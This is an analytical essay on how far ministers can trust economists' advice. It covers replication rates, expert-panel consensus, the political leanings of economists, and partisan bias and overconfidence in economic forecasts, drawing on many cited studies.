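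Scientists are too optimistic about whether findings in their own fields will replicate, though perhaps to different degrees. The psychologists who forecast the 44 replications gave them a 54 per cent chance of success on average, but the estimated success rate was 32 per cent. Economists surveyed about the 18 experiments in their field gave them about a 71 per cent chance, and 61 per cent succeeded.

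### The evidence behind economic policy

Most of the research that economists bring to ministers can't be replicated in this way, because it studies events that can't be repeated, such as the introduction of Germany's minimum wage. Researchers can only go back to the original data, either to check that they get the published numbers, which is called reproduction, or to see whether other reasonable methods lead to the same conclusion.

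Economics does fairly well on reproduction, partly because its leading journals require authors to provide their data and code. A team led by Abel Brodeur checked 110 recent articles from economics and political science journals and could reproduce more than 85 per cent of the results. Psychology's record is mixed. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) covers 64 articles from one of the field's main journals. Teams fully reproduced 58 per cent of the articles from the final data, but only 28 per cent when they started from the raw data. The main difficulty was working out how the authors had cleaned the data and which participants they had excluded.

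Stricter checks find more problems in economics too. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun the published code and data for 4,452 articles in five economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices (78 per cent). One wrong number in an appendix is enough for a flag and may not affect anything important, so this result conflicts less with Brodeur's figure than it seems to.

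Even when a paper's numbers are correct, another analyst might get different ones from the same data. *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a project in which more than 450 researchers reanalysed the data from 100 papers in economics, political science, psychology and related fields. They reached the same conclusion as the original paper in 74 per cent of the reanalyses and the opposite conclusion in only 2 per cent. But just 34 per cent of the estimates were very close to the published ones, and the average effect fell by about a third. A finance minister can therefore put more trust in the direction of a published effect than in its size, even though the size sometimes decides whether a policy is worth its cost.

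Many laboratory findings about cancer turn out to be wrong, but regulators normally require trials on patients before they approve a drug, and most candidate drugs fail these trials. Economic policy usually lacks this safeguard. A government can pass a tax reform based on a few studies and a model, without any comparable test.

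## Agreement among economists and the effect of their political leanings

A minister who can't run a trial can still ask whether economists agree. Since 2011 the University of Chicago's business school has regularly put policy questions to a panel of leading economists and published each member's answer. Journalists often quote the results as the view of the profession. Agreement on the panel deserves more weight if the economists reached the same answer from separate evidence than if their shared politics would have led them to it anyway.

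### What leading economists agree on

The panel, once called the IGM panel and now run by Chicago's Clark Center, began with 41 senior professors from seven top American departments. The organisers chose people who differed in age, specialism and politics. Members say whether they agree with a statement, disagree or are uncertain, and rate their confidence from one to ten. According to the Clark Center Forum's *US Economic Experts Panel*, the centre now polls more than 80 economists across its American and European panels.

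The panel's members largely agree on some questions and are divided on others. In 2012, 81 per cent rejected the claim that rent control had improved the supply and quality of affordable housing, and 2 per cent accepted it. That year 80 per cent also agreed that the 2009 stimulus had lowered unemployment, which was the direction Romer and Bernstein had predicted. Only 46 per cent agreed that the stimulus's benefits would exceed its costs, while 27 per cent were uncertain and 12 per cent disagreed. In 2015 the panel split almost evenly on whether a $15 minimum wage would substantially reduce employment among low-paid workers, with 26 per cent agreeing, 24 per cent disagreeing and 38 per cent uncertain.

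In *Views among Economists*, Gordon and Dahl (2013) analysed the panel's first 80 questions and found a "remarkably high degree of consensus". Only 6 per cent of answers went against the majority, meaning that a member disagreed when the panel leaned towards agreeing, or the reverse. On 32 questions, no answers did. But about a quarter of all answers were "uncertain" or "no opinion", which Gordon and Dahl did not count as dissent. One statement was that the Federal Reserve's new policies would raise growth in 2012 by at least one percentage point. Nobody agreed, 54 per cent disagreed and 41 per cent were uncertain, which Gordon and Dahl treated as consensus.

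Members agreed most where economists had done the most research. The share of uncertain answers was about 25 percentage points lower on topics with a large literature than on topics with none, and the share of dissenting answers was about 8 points lower. The panel disagreed most about whether fracking would significantly boost American exports, which had been little studied at the time. Gordon and Dahl judged for themselves which literatures were large, but the differences are big enough that a few questionable judgments would not eliminate them.

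The choice of questions also affects how united the panel looks. Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, call some of the questions "softball", such as those on the gold standard, Cuba's state-run economy and whether people who refuse vaccines put others at risk. A guest contributor to Bet On It's *An Amazing Consensus among Economists* makes the same complaint and also objects to treating 41 hand-picked professors as the whole profession. A survey's organisers could make economists look as united or as divided as they liked by their choice of questions.

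The wording of the statements also affects how members answer. Several commented that they expected the Federal Reserve's policies to help, but by less than a full percentage point. Since September 2022 the panel has used only two words, "substantial" and "measurable", to describe the size of effects. Some statements still combine two claims, which leaves no obvious answer for a member who accepts only one. In November 2026, for example, one statement was that taxing earnings above the current Social Security cap, without raising benefits, would substantially improve the programme's finances and also make it more progressive.

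### What the wider profession thinks

The American Economic Association (AEA), the profession's main American body, has a much broader membership. Researchers have surveyed its members about once a decade since 1976. *Consensus among economists 2020* (Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez, 2021) reports the latest survey, which ran from December 2020 into 2021. Members could agree, agree with a proviso or disagree with each of 46 statements, and the main results come from 1,422 members.

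| Statement | Agree, 2020–21 | Agree with proviso, 2020–21 | Disagree, 2020–21 | Agree, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration generally benefits the US economy | 78% | 19% | 3% | – |
| Climate change is a major risk to the US economy | 72% | 14% | 14% | – |
| Tariffs and import quotas usually reduce welfare | 69% | 25% | 5% | 78% |
| US incomes should be more equal | 65% | 21% | 14% | 41% |
| Fiscal policy significantly stimulates a weak economy | 63% | 32% | 6% | 58% |
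| Too much money growth is the main cause of inflation | 34% | 37% | 29% | 43% |
| A minimum wage raises unemployment among young and unskilled workers | 30% | 35% | 35% | 63% |
| Government spending should fall as a share of GDP | 23% | 20% | 57% | 42% |
| A large federal deficit harms the economy | 20% | 42% | 39% | 40% |

Economists' views on the minimum wage, which Hanson used in 2006 as an example of the public defying economists, have changed considerably. In the 2000 survey, 46 per cent of members agreed outright that a minimum wage raises unemployment among the young and unskilled, and another 28 per cent agreed with a proviso. By 2020 outright agreement had fallen to 30 per cent. Anyone who deferred to the average economist in 1990 would have had to change their mind since.

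Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez conclude that economists agree more than they used to. Of the 22 statements that appeared in all four waves from 1990 onwards, 2 met their standard for "strong" consensus in 1990 and 7 did in 2020. Their weaker grades of consensus are much less informative. They count agreement with a proviso as agreement, so people who picked among the three possible answers at random would "agree" about 67 per cent of the time, which is the level that counts as consensus on one of the tests. They labelled the statement about inflation and money growth "substantial consensus", although members split almost equally among the three answers.

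It is also unclear why views have changed. Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez suspect that new research persuaded economists, which is plausible for the minimum wage. But the earlier waves did not report members' politics, so a change in who belongs to the AEA, or in who answers surveys, could explain part of the shift. In the latest wave, the association contacted only the members who had said they were willing to take part in research, about 8,100 people, and about 22 per cent replied.

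### When agreement is evidence

Fifty economists who agree are worth more than one, but usually far less than fifty. Suppose each of n experts estimates some quantity, such as the number of jobs a tariff will destroy, and that their errors have variance σ² (the average squared error, if they are right on average). Let ρ be the correlation between any two experts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the experts' average is then

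σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Asking more people shrinks the second part, because individual mistakes cancel out, but not the first, which comes from mistakes the experts share. With 50 experts and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is σ² × (0.3 + 0.7/50), or 0.314σ². The 50 experts therefore provide about as much information as three with unrelated errors, for whom the variance would be σ²/3, or 0.333σ². Adding another 50 only lowers the variance to 0.307σ², and no panel with this correlation, however large, could get it below 0.3σ².

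A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for at least one group of academics. In DellaVigna and Pope's typing contest, the typical academic's forecast missed by 169 points. If the academics' errors had a correlation of 0.3, the formula implies that the average of five forecasts would miss by about 112 points and the average of all 208 by about 93. The actual figures were 114 and 94. The correlation will differ on other tasks, but the contest shows why the first few opinions help much more than the next two hundred.

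Economists share errors because they learn from the same textbooks and read the same studies. If 50 of them believe that a tax cut will pay for itself because of one influential paper, their agreement provides about as much evidence as the paper itself. Comparing their answers can't reveal a mistake they all make, because it doesn't cause any disagreement. Gordon and Dahl calculated an average correlation of 0.08 between the answers of pairs of panel members. Measuring the correlation between their errors would require the right answers, which are rarely known for policy questions.

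Agreement is good evidence for a claim when the experts would probably not have agreed if it were false. Suppose a minister thinks a claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and that economists would agree with it 90 per cent of the time if it were true but only 10 per cent of the time if it were false. Their agreement should then raise the minister's confidence to 90 per cent. But if the claim suits their politics, and they would agree with it 80 per cent of the time even if it were false, equally strong agreement among the same number of economists should raise the minister's confidence to only 53 per cent.

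### Camps or a spectrum

Gordon and Dahl looked for signs that politics was behind the panel's disagreements, and found few. They used cluster analysis to look for groups of members whose answers were similar to one another's and different from everyone else's. They found no large camps, only three or four members with unusual views. Members who taught in the same department or had trained at the same university were no more likely than others to agree. Pairs who had worked in Washington for the same party tended to agree, though the evidence was weak, and pairs who had worked for opposite parties were no more likely than others to disagree.

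Gordon and Dahl also picked the questions most likely to divide left from right and labelled one answer to each as the free-market answer. These answers seemed to be spread among the panel members by chance. If the panel contained two camps, some members should have given the free-market answer repeatedly while others kept rejecting it.

Van Gunten and colleagues analysed the same panel's answers up to May 2016, by which time it had considered nearly 200 questions. They used principal components analysis, which finds the line that best captures how people's answers vary together, and found that the line ran from support for free markets to support for state intervention. Members who supported school vouchers, for example, were more likely to think that laws against ticket scalping hurt consumers, and less likely to approve of the 2009 stimulus. Their views were ideological in the sense that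 a member's position on one issue helped to predict their position on others that had little to do with it.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the methods detect different patterns. Taller people usually have longer arms, so principal components analysis would find a link between height and arm length. Cluster analysis would find no separate tall and short groups, because most people are somewhere in the middle. Van Gunten and colleagues likewise found a large centre on the panel, with no gap between left and right, and they reject the idea that economics is polarised.

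The market-versus-state line accounts for only 10 to 12 per cent of the variation in the panel's answers, so most disagreement has other causes. But it is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because when Van Gunten and colleagues shuffled the answers at random 1,000 times, no line accounted for as much. Members' positions were also stable. For the 31 who took part in both the earlier and the later years, positions calculated from two largely different sets of questions correlated at 0.85.

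Those positions also match what outsiders would expect. Members with Republican or conservative ties were on the free-market side, and professors at Chicago, Stanford and Yale were closer to that side than those at Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Berkeley. Party ties and department together explained about 43 per cent of the differences in position. That estimate comes from 47 people, only five of whom had conservative ties, so it could easily be too high or too low. Where members trained made no clear difference, which suggests that departments hire like-minded people more than they change their students' views.

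Gordon and Dahl's test of the politically charged questions is harder to reconcile with these results. But they had only about a year of answers and had to decide in advance which ones were the free-market answers, so their test could easily have missed a moderate political pattern. The later study had more than twice as many questions and used the answers themselves to work out which issues went together, so it is the better guide to whether politics plays any part. Gordon and Dahl are still right that the panel has no opposing camps.

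The same pattern is stronger in the wider profession. Van Gunten's *Mapping Economists' Belief Spaces Using Survey Data* finds that the divide between favouring markets and favouring the state accounts for 31 to 33 per cent of the variation in the AEA surveys of 2000 and 2011. In 2011, 98 per cent of the 50 members furthest towards the free-market end wanted government spending to fall as a share of GDP, while 94 per cent of the 50 at the other end did not. The issues that most divided economists were largely the ones that divided Republican and Democratic convention delegates in 2000.

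The AEA survey questions are broad, covering redistribution and the size of government, while many of the panel's questions concern narrow points such as student loan rates. The figure of 31 to 33 per cent therefore doesn't show that AEA members are three times as ideological as the panel. In another survey, designed to test belief in free markets, the line accounted for 49 per cent.

Economists' answers on trade and exchange rates were the least related to their politics. Economists on the left and right mostly agree that tariffs reduce welfare, so political bias is a poor explanation for that agreement. Their views on government spending and the minimum wage are much more closely tied to their general political outlook, so a minister taking advice on these questions should want to know the adviser's leanings. Economists with strong ideological leanings also express more certainty on such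 questions.

Economists who enter public debate may be more divided than their colleagues. *Divided We Stand* (2023) studied economists who sign political petitions and found a split much like the one between the American parties. But petition signers are by definition politically active, and ministers and journalists are more likely to have heard of them than of their many centrist colleagues.

### Politics and published estimates

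Economists can hold strong political views without letting them affect their research. Their research may also shape their politics, for example if an economist favours lower taxes because their research shows that high taxes do a lot of harm. Three studies have tried to find out whether politics affects economists' judgement or researchers' estimates, and each has a serious weakness.

Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024), in *Political Language in Economics*, used the wording of academic articles to predict economists' political leanings. They trained a computer model to recognise the phrases that distinguished left from right among economists whose leanings were known from campaign donations or petitions, then applied it to economists with no such record. An early version classified about 69 per cent of economists correctly.

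The researchers compared economists' predicted political leanings with their published estimates of quantities that matter for policy. One was the taxable income elasticity, which measures how much less income people report when their tax rate rises. Left-leaning economists tended to publish smaller estimates, which justify higher taxes on the rich. The ideal top tax rate was 84 per cent using the most left-wing author's estimate and 58 per cent using the most right-wing author's.

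A fairly small difference in estimates can produce that gap. In the usual formula, the top rate that raises the most revenue is 1/(1 + ae), where e is the elasticity and a describes how top incomes are spread out (about 1.5 in America). With that value of a, a rate of 84 per cent corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.13, and 58 per cent to about 0.48. A minister might read both estimates as roughly agreeing that people respond only modestly to taxes, and then receive opposite advice about whether to raise them.

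The 26-point gap is between the two political extremes, so typical left-leaning and right-leaning economists are much closer together. The study also can't show what causes the link between economists' politics and their findings. Jelveh and colleagues found that economists of different leanings tend to work in different fields, but the link also appeared among economists estimating the same quantity. These economists may still have chosen different methods or data for good reasons, and some may have adopted their politics because of what they found.

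In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), George Borjas and Nate Breznau could rule out some of these explanations, because the researchers they studied all had the same data and had said beforehand whether they wanted immigration laws to be looser or stricter. They reanalysed an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams examined whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive effects.

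Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it had more positive effects on support for social programmes, and teams that opposed it tended to find more negative ones. The difference seemed to come from technical choices, such as whether to measure how many immigrants lived in a country or how fast they were arriving, and how to simplify the survey answers. In an earlier version of the paper, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, Borjas and Breznau report that other participants rated the methods of teams with strong views on either side lower. The two wrote in City Journal that teams' politics had a small effect on average, but that only teams with the matching politics made the most slanted combinations of choices.

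Other researchers soon challenged the result. Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the published numbers but found that they depended on a coding error. The error had effectively excluded 80 data points, equivalent to about 6 per cent of the estimates, from four teams whose results contradicted the theory. The link between views and results disappeared after the correction. Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* goes further and says the experiment arguably shows no detectable bias.

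A finding that depends on leaving out four of 71 teams is too weak to rely on. The experiment's original organisers, including Breznau, had reported in 2022 that researchers' prior beliefs barely predicted their results, though 71 teams are too few to rule out a small bias. Most participants were sociologists and political scientists, so the experiment would be weak evidence about economists even if the finding were reliable.

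### Judging a claim by its author

In *Who said or what said?* (2023), Mohsen Javdani and Ha-Joon Chang tested whether economists judge a statement by its content or by who said it. They showed statements by prominent economists to 2,425 economists in 19 countries. They randomly assigned participants to see a statement under a mainstream economist's name, under the name of someone outside the mainstream, or with no name.

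Replacing a mainstream name with a less mainstream one as the source of a statement reduced participants' agreement with it by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That is enough to move someone from the median to a point where about 60 per cent of colleagues agree more strongly. Yet 82 per cent of participants said people should judge a statement only by its content.

It is sometimes reasonable to consider who made a statement. An engineer whose bridges have stood for decades gives better evidence that a new design is safe than a stranger who says the same thing. A name can also make a vague statement clearer, because readers know what the author usually means. Javdani and Chang considered whether participants were sensibly using names as evidence, and their abstract gives three reasons to doubt it. Changing the name did not affect participants' confidence in their answers. It affected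 specialists in the subject about as much as other economists, although specialists should need the hint less. The size of the effect also varied a lot with participants' own politics.

These are reasonable arguments, but they don't separate political bias from respect for famous names. Agreement also fell when the name was removed, which left economists no source whose ideology they could object to. At least part of the effect therefore seems to come from economists giving extra credit to well-known mainstream colleagues. For a minister, that may be as worrying as political bias. If economists accept a claim partly because a respected colleague made it, their errors are correlated, and a panel of 50 contains fewer than 50 independent opinions.

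The economists in the experiment were asked for quick reactions to general statements, and they may be more careful when they referee a paper or estimate the cost of a tax cut. But because the names were assigned at random, the experiment is stronger evidence than the other two studies that economists judge claims by more than their content.

### A profession that leans left, but less than most

Economists tend to be more liberal than the American public. In the latest AEA survey, 47 per cent of those who described their politics called themselves liberal or very liberal, 42 per cent moderate and 11 per cent conservative or very conservative. In Gallup's polls around the same time, about 25 per cent of American adults called themselves liberal and 36 per cent conservative.

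Most other academic fields lean further left than economics. In *Homogenous* (2018), Mitchell Langbert of Brooklyn College checked the voter registration of 8,688 professors at 51 leading liberal arts colleges.

| Field | Registered Democrats per Republican |
|---|---|
| Engineering | 1.6 |
| Chemistry | 5.2 |
| Economics | 5.5 |
| Mathematics | 5.6 |
| Physics | 6.2 |
| Political science | 8.2 |
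| Psychology | 16.8 |
| History | 17.4 |
| Sociology | 43.8 |

In an earlier study of 40 leading universities, Langbert, Anthony Quain and Daniel Klein found 4.5 Democrats per Republican in economics, compared with 17.4 in psychology and 33.5 in history. These ratios exclude economists in business or government, and professors who registered with neither party or could not be found in the records. But they are consistent with the AEA survey, in which liberals outnumbered conservatives by about four to one. Economists are politically closer to physicists and chemists than to sociologists.

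A profession's political imbalance doesn't necessarily make its conclusions wrong. Langbert found 27 Democrats per Republican among geoscientists, but few people doubt geologists' estimates of the age of rocks for that reason. The truth also doesn't have to lie halfway between the parties, so hiring more conservatives could make economists' average estimate better or worse. Economists' findings don't simply follow their party, either. Left-leaning members in the AEA survey overwhelmingly believe that tariffs reduce welfare, as economists did in 1990, when many Democratic politicians wanted more protection from imports.

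A politically skewed profession produces skewed estimates only if researchers' politics affect their results. Suppose the average left-leaning economist and the average right-leaning economist disagree about the best top tax rate. If a share s of economists lean left, the profession's average will differ from that of an evenly balanced profession by (s − 0.5) times the gap between them. With 4.5 left-leaning economists for each right-leaning one, s is about 0.82. If the two sides were 5 percentage points apart, the average would move by about 1.6 points. If every economist stood at one of the two extremes that Jelveh and colleagues found, which is far from true, the average would move by about 8 points.

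This calculation leaves out indirect effects. Economists choose which questions to study, and a profession with few conservatives may put less effort into finding the costs of programmes that most of its members like. Referees may also be less critical of results they agree with. A mistake that suits nearly everyone can then last longer, because few people have a reason to look for it. Economics has some protection against this, since it has enough members on each side of the debate over markets and the state to argue with one another. It has more protection than sociology, where Democrats outnumber Republicans by more than 40 to 1.

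The skew matters most directly when economists say what a government ought to do. In the AEA survey, 86 per cent agreed, some with provisos, that American incomes should be more equal. This is partly a value judgment, so a minister could reasonably defer to economists on how much a tax on the rich would raise but disagree with them on whether to introduce it.

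## Telling calibrated judgement from ideology

A minister who asks how much a tax on the rich would raise may get a high estimate from a left-leaning economist and a low one from a right-leaning economist, with both sounding certain. At least one of them is wrong, but their disagreement doesn't show which. An estimate can be right or wrong whether or not politics shaped it. The minister needs to know how much each estimate depends on what the economist already believed, and whether such beliefs have matched events in the past.

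### How an honest forecast can follow party lines

Economists often model a forecast as a mixture of a prior, which is what the forecaster believed before seeing the latest evidence, and a signal, which is what that evidence points to:

forecast = w × prior + (1 − w) × signal

The weight on the prior is

w = σs²/(σs² + σp²)

where σs² and σp² are the variances of the signal and the prior. A forecaster should therefore lean on the prior when the evidence is poor, and on the evidence when the prior was little more than a guess. If both variances are correct and the two sources err independently, no other weighting gives a smaller average squared error.

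Suppose a new Republican president takes office. A Republican forecaster initially expects growth of 3 per cent and a Democratic one expects 2 per cent. Both then see the same business surveys, which point to 2 per cent. If the prior and the survey signal have equal variances, the weight on the prior, w, is 0.5 and the forecasts become 2.5 and 2 per cent. If the signal's variance is a quarter of the prior's, w is 0.2 and the forecasts become 2.2 and 2 per cent. The gap between the forecasts is always w times the difference between the priors, whatever the surveys show.

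Both forecasters in this example are honest and use the evidence correctly, yet they disagree along party lines. Whether the Republican's prior is biased depends on how fast the economy grows under presidents like this one. If growth averages 3 per cent, the Democrat's prior is the biased one, even though the surveys supported it this time.

Politics can also make a forecaster too sure of a prior. Suppose the signal and the prior both have a variance of 1, but the Republican believes the prior's variance is 0.25. The weight on the prior rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the forecast from 2.5 to 2.8 per cent. The Republican also expects typical errors of about 0.45 points, when they will be about 0.82. Del Negro found roughly this degree of overprecision in forecasts one to two years ahead, although those data don't show that politics caused it.

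The model assumes that everyone interprets the evidence the same way, which may be false. Jeong, Jo and Shim (2025), in *When News Isn't Just News*, found that American households saw economic news as more favourable when their own party was in power. Better evidence removes disagreement that comes from priors, but not disagreement about what the evidence means. If the Republican forecaster thought the surveys pointed to 2.4 per cent instead of 2, the gap would be 0.7 points with equal variances, and still 0.52 points with the more precise signal.

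Professional forecasters seem to disagree both because they start from different beliefs, or priors, and because they interpret news differently. According to *Are professional forecasters Bayesian*, Lahiri and Sheng found in 2008 that priors explained most of the disagreement at long horizons, while interpretation mattered more at short ones. Patton and Timmermann also found that priors mattered most. A minister can therefore expect an adviser's politics to show most in long-range forecasts and forecasts of things that are hard to measure.

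### Forecasters matched to their parties

The Wall Street Journal's survey of economists names its forecasters, unlike the Philadelphia Fed's, so researchers can look up their politics. Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025) did this in *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, using records of political donations, voter registrations and partisan jobs. Lakdawala writes that the survey covered more than 300 economists over nearly 40 years, and that the team could identify the politics of 122.

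Republican forecasters predicted 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more growth than Democratic ones when a Republican was president. That is about 10 to 15 per cent of average growth, according to Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?* Under Democratic presidents, the two groups' growth forecasts were almost identical. Kay and colleagues found no partisan gap in forecasts of inflation, unemployment or interest rates.

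They explain this with the prior-and-signal model. Growth is harder to forecast than the other variables, so forecasters rely more on their priors, which are influenced by their politics. American households show a similar pattern. *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses* (2026) covers 12 presidential elections and finds that people's expectations for the national economy flipped when the other party won, but their expectations for their own finances did not. People know a lot about their own jobs and bills, so they have less need to rely on political priors.

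The lack of a gap in unemployment forecasts supports the model less than it seems to. By a common rule of thumb, unemployment is about half a point lower when output is 1 per cent higher. An extra 0.4 points of annual growth adds only 0.2 per cent to output over half a year, so unemployment should be just 0.1 points lower. In the data from an earlier version of *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues, 2023), presented at a conference that July, the 95 per cent interval for the unemployment gap only just reaches 0.1, so even forecasters with strong political views about growth would have produced a gap too small to detect reliably.

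The result for inflation is less certain still, since the estimates don't rule out a partisan gap of up to a third of a point. When inflation rose under President Biden, Republican forecasters did predict higher inflation than Democratic forecasters. The model can also explain that gap, because inflation had become harder to predict, but this is only one episode.

### Which side was biased

In the first draft of *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, from February 2023, Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues reported that forecasters from both parties were more optimistic when their own party held the White House. By July they had added data from before 2003 and after early 2020, and only the Republican forecasters showed this pattern. The table gives average forecasts of growth two quarters ahead.

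| | February 2023 draft (62 forecasters, 2003–20) | July 2023 version (111 forecasters, 1986–2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, under Democratic presidents | 2.64% | 2.60% |
| Republicans, under Democratic presidents | 2.64% | 2.64% |
| Democrats, under Republican presidents | 2.49% | 2.68% |
| Republicans, under Republican presidents | 2.90% | 3.11% |
| Gap under Republican presidents (points) | 0.41 | 0.44 |

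The gap between Republican and Democratic forecasters under Republican presidents hardly changed between versions of the paper. It also remained when the researchers left out any one president or trimmed the most extreme forecasts. But the versions differed on which party's forecasters had moved. Answering that question requires comparing each group's forecasts under different presidents, and those forecasts also depend on how the economy was doing. The February draft had only three presidents to compare. The gap shows that the two groups disagree under Republican presidents, but not whether the Republicans are too hopeful or the Democrats too gloomy.

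Comparing forecasts with outcomes can help to distinguish calibrated judgement from ideology. In the July 2023 data, the average Democratic forecast missed actual growth by 2.96 points under Republican presidents, and the average Republican forecast missed by 3.16. Under Democratic presidents, the errors were 1.33 and 1.39 points respectively. The 2025 paper likewise concludes that Republican forecasters are less accurate under Republican presidents, and attributes this to partisan optimism.

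That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. The July version estimates in two ways how much the Republicans' relative accuracy worsened under their own presidents. The simpler estimate is 0.27 points with a standard error of 0.39, so it could easily be due to chance. The other, which adjusts for each forecaster's usual accuracy and for how hard each month was to forecast, is 0.17 points and statistically significant. But the significance test treats forecasters' errors as largely independent, although they were all predicting the same economy.

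All four American recessions between 1986 and 2023 began under Republican presidents. Growth in a recession falls short of nearly everyone's forecast, so the forecasters who expected the most growth make the largest errors. With one or two fewer recessions, the Republican forecasters' optimism might have made their forecasts little or no less accurate. Four recessions are too few to show that they were wrong to be optimistic rather than unlucky.

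### Sincere belief, loyalty or strategy

Kay and colleagues think the Republican forecasters sincerely believe that tax cuts raise growth a lot. They used Google search data to measure when tax cuts were in the news, and found that Republican forecasters became more optimistic at those times. The July 2023 version also found that the parties' forecasts moved apart or together around midterm elections as control of Congress changed, even though the president stayed the same. It estimated that when a party won the House, its forecasters' growth forecasts rose by almost 0.2 points relative to the other side's. Congress writes tax law, so this fits a belief about policy better than it fits personal loyalty to a president.

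The tax explanation does not fit Bill Clinton's presidency well, though. Someone who thinks tax cuts raise growth should also think tax rises lower it, so Republicans should have forecast slower growth than Democrats after Clinton raised taxes in 1993. Yet the two groups' forecasts were virtually identical under Clinton, as they were under Obama and Biden. Comparing forecasts made just before and after particular tax laws would test the explanation better than comparing averages over whole presidencies.

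Forecasters might also bias their predictions on purpose. *Biased Forecasts and Voting* uses the Brexit referendum to study a forecaster who favours one side and must choose between lying to sway voters and keeping a reputation for honesty. A forecaster who is sincerely optimistic can publish the same number as one who is lying, so we can't distinguish them by their forecast errors alone.

Comparing forecasters' predictions with their decisions can help separate judgement from ideology. In *Partisan Fed*, Pagliuca (2025) studied forecasts and transcripts from 80 members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee between 1992 and 2019. After the White House changed hands, members from the new president's party tended to predict too much growth and too little inflation. The bias equalled 4 to 8 per cent of their average error. They also wanted interest rates about 0.05 percentage points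 lower than their own forecasts implied under a standard rule, which Pagliuca takes as a sign that some were trying to help the president. The difference is tiny, and a member might have a sincere reason to depart from the rule, such as caring more about unemployment. But it would be hard to explain why that concern changed with the party in power.

Even the Fed's staff economists, who don't vote on interest rates, may not be neutral. *Inflated Expectations* finds that they predicted too much inflation under Democratic presidents and too little under Republicans, after allowing for changes in monetary policy. Pagliuca reports that the size of the staff's errors did not change around elections that switched the president's party, and so uses their recommendations as a politically neutral benchmark. If the staff are politically biased, Pagliuca's estimate of how far the Fed's rate-setting committee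 strays from neutral policy is wrong.

### Confidence when nobody knows the answer

Most questions that divide economists politically can't be checked against an outcome as clear as next quarter's growth. In *Are economists overconfident?*, Kozlowski and Van Gunten (2023) instead used the Chicago panel's ten-point confidence ratings to look for ideology. The two sociologists analysed 8,425 answers from 49 of the 51 economists who had served on the panel up to May 2018.

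Kozlowski and Van Gunten had no outcomes to score the answers against, so they compared economists' confidence with a standard they call "reflexive confidence". Under this standard, economists should be more confident when their colleagues agree and when the question falls in their own field, and less confident when the profession is divided. They then measured how strongly each economist's answers followed a spectrum from free markets to state intervention, and how closely each question related to that spectrum. Questions about the minimum wage and the rescue of the car industry were among the most closely related.

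The panel mostly met the standard. Members were about 3 points less confident on questions that split them evenly between agreeing and disagreeing than on questions where they all agreed. Those who worked in the relevant field were about 0.9 points more confident. Economists with strong ideological leanings were not clearly more confident in general. But on the fifth of questions most closely tied to ideology, the most ideological fifth of economists were 1.2 points more confident than the least ideological fifth, a bigger difference than the one associated with expertise. This was true of both free-market and interventionist economists.

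One explanation, based on the prior-and-signal model, is that an economist who starts with a firm prior will feel sure of the answer even when there is little evidence. Economists can draw such priors from the market-versus-state debate when the question is about schools, banks or wages, but not when it is about how to measure well-being in poor countries. On that question, ideological economists were no more confident than others.

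Kozlowski and Van Gunten also found that ideological economists rarely chose "uncertain" on the most political questions. For the single most political question, they estimate that the probability of choosing it was below 5 per cent for ideological economists and about 20 per cent for economists with no ideological pattern. This result is partly circular, because they calculated ideological strength from the same answers, and anyone who often answers "uncertain" on political questions ends up near the middle of the scale. The confidence ratings are better evidence because they were not used to build the scale, and the analysis adjusts for how often each economist chose "uncertain".

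The standard of reflexive confidence measures agreement with colleagues, who can be wrong. In January 2008, an economist who confidently shared the average forecast of American growth for 2009 would have met the standard but been wrong by about 6 percentage points. An economist who firmly doubted that the minimum wage reduces employment would have looked overconfident in 1990, though many economists have since moved towards that view. Kozlowski and Van Gunten say they use the standard as a point of comparison, not as an ideal.

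Confident disagreement can reveal overconfidence even when the outcome is unknown. On school vouchers, one panel member strongly agreed with the statement and another disagreed, and both rated their confidence 10 out of 10. The panel doesn't define its scale as a probability, but suppose that 10 means 95 per cent sure. Whichever economist is right gets a Brier score of 0.0025, and the other gets 0.9025. Their average is 0.45 whoever is right, much worse than the 0.25 each would have scored by saying "50 per cent". As a pair they are overconfident, although one of them may have had excellent reasons to be sure. A minister who hears only one of them can't detect this overconfidence.

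### What scoring can separate

Lakdawala writes that nobody yet knows how to reduce partisan bias in forecasts, and doubts that averaging many forecasts removes it. In the July 2023 data, the average of the Republican and Democratic forecasts is about 2.9 per cent growth under Republican presidents. That average halves the Republicans' error if the Democrats' prior is right, but is less accurate than the Republicans' own forecast if theirs is right.

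Paying people to be accurate can separate what they believe from what they say. Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, asked about 1,500 Americans to predict inflation, some before the 2024 presidential election, some after Donald Trump took office and some at both times. They paid some people a flat fee and promised others up to $10, depending on their accuracy, to be paid a year later. In March 2025, among those paid the flat fee, Democrats on average expected prices to rise by 11.6 per cent over the next year, while Republicans expected them to fall by 2.1 per cent. Across the experiment, paying for accuracy reduced the gap between the parties by about 70 per cent.

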